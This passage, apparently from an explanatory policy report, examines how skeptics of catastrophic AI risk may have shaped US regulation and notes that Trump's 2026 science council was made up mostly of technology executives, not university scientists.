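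The skeptics may also have influenced officials' starting point. Frazier and Rozenshtein observed that voluntary review had become the most this administration would consider, whereas Biden's 2023 order had made reports compulsory. Ng wrote that it had taken "a lot of work" to defeat earlier rules based on fears of extinction. If he was right, the scientists' campaign of 2023 and 2024 could have narrowed the choices available in 2026, even if nobody consulted the scientists that year. But investors and Republican politicians had pushed in the same direction, and Trump himself disliked regulation.

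### Whom the White House treats as experts

Trump reestablished his science council in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) announced that it would have up to 24 members, including leading scientists and technologists from industry, universities and government. Trump named the first 13 in March 2026. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) reports that only one of them, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist.

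Eleven of the others were current or former company leaders or founders, including Zuckerberg, Huang, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Lisa Su of AMD. The remaining member was the investor Marc Andreessen. Sacks and Michael Kratsios were co-chairs. The list did not include LeCun, Ng or Li, nor did it include Hinton or Bengio, who were on the other side of the argument.

Counting members by their jobs understates the council's technical knowledge. Su, for example, has a doctorate in electrical engineering. The White House also said it would appoint more members. But the council's makeup still differs greatly from that of the council in Trump's first term. Eight of the 15 people who served on the earlier council were university scientists. Of the seven from industry, five were heads of research or chief technology officers and two were chief executives.

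The White House mostly chose company executives to advise the president on science, including several with a direct financial interest in AI policy. Executives can pass on scientists' arguments, and Zuckerberg had employed LeCun for more than a decade. But if Trump had wanted advice from scientists who doubted catastrophic risk, he could have appointed them. Ng would have been an easy choice, since he had publicly welcomed the change of policy in 2025.

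Asked about the influence of *All-In* and its circle, the White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump had always heard "a variety of opinions from a variety of subject matter experts". Trump's advisers did disagree about the May order, at least, and so did the companies. Desai did not mention scientists, but he defended the president's "open line of communication with tech leaders" and credited it with widening America's lead in technology.
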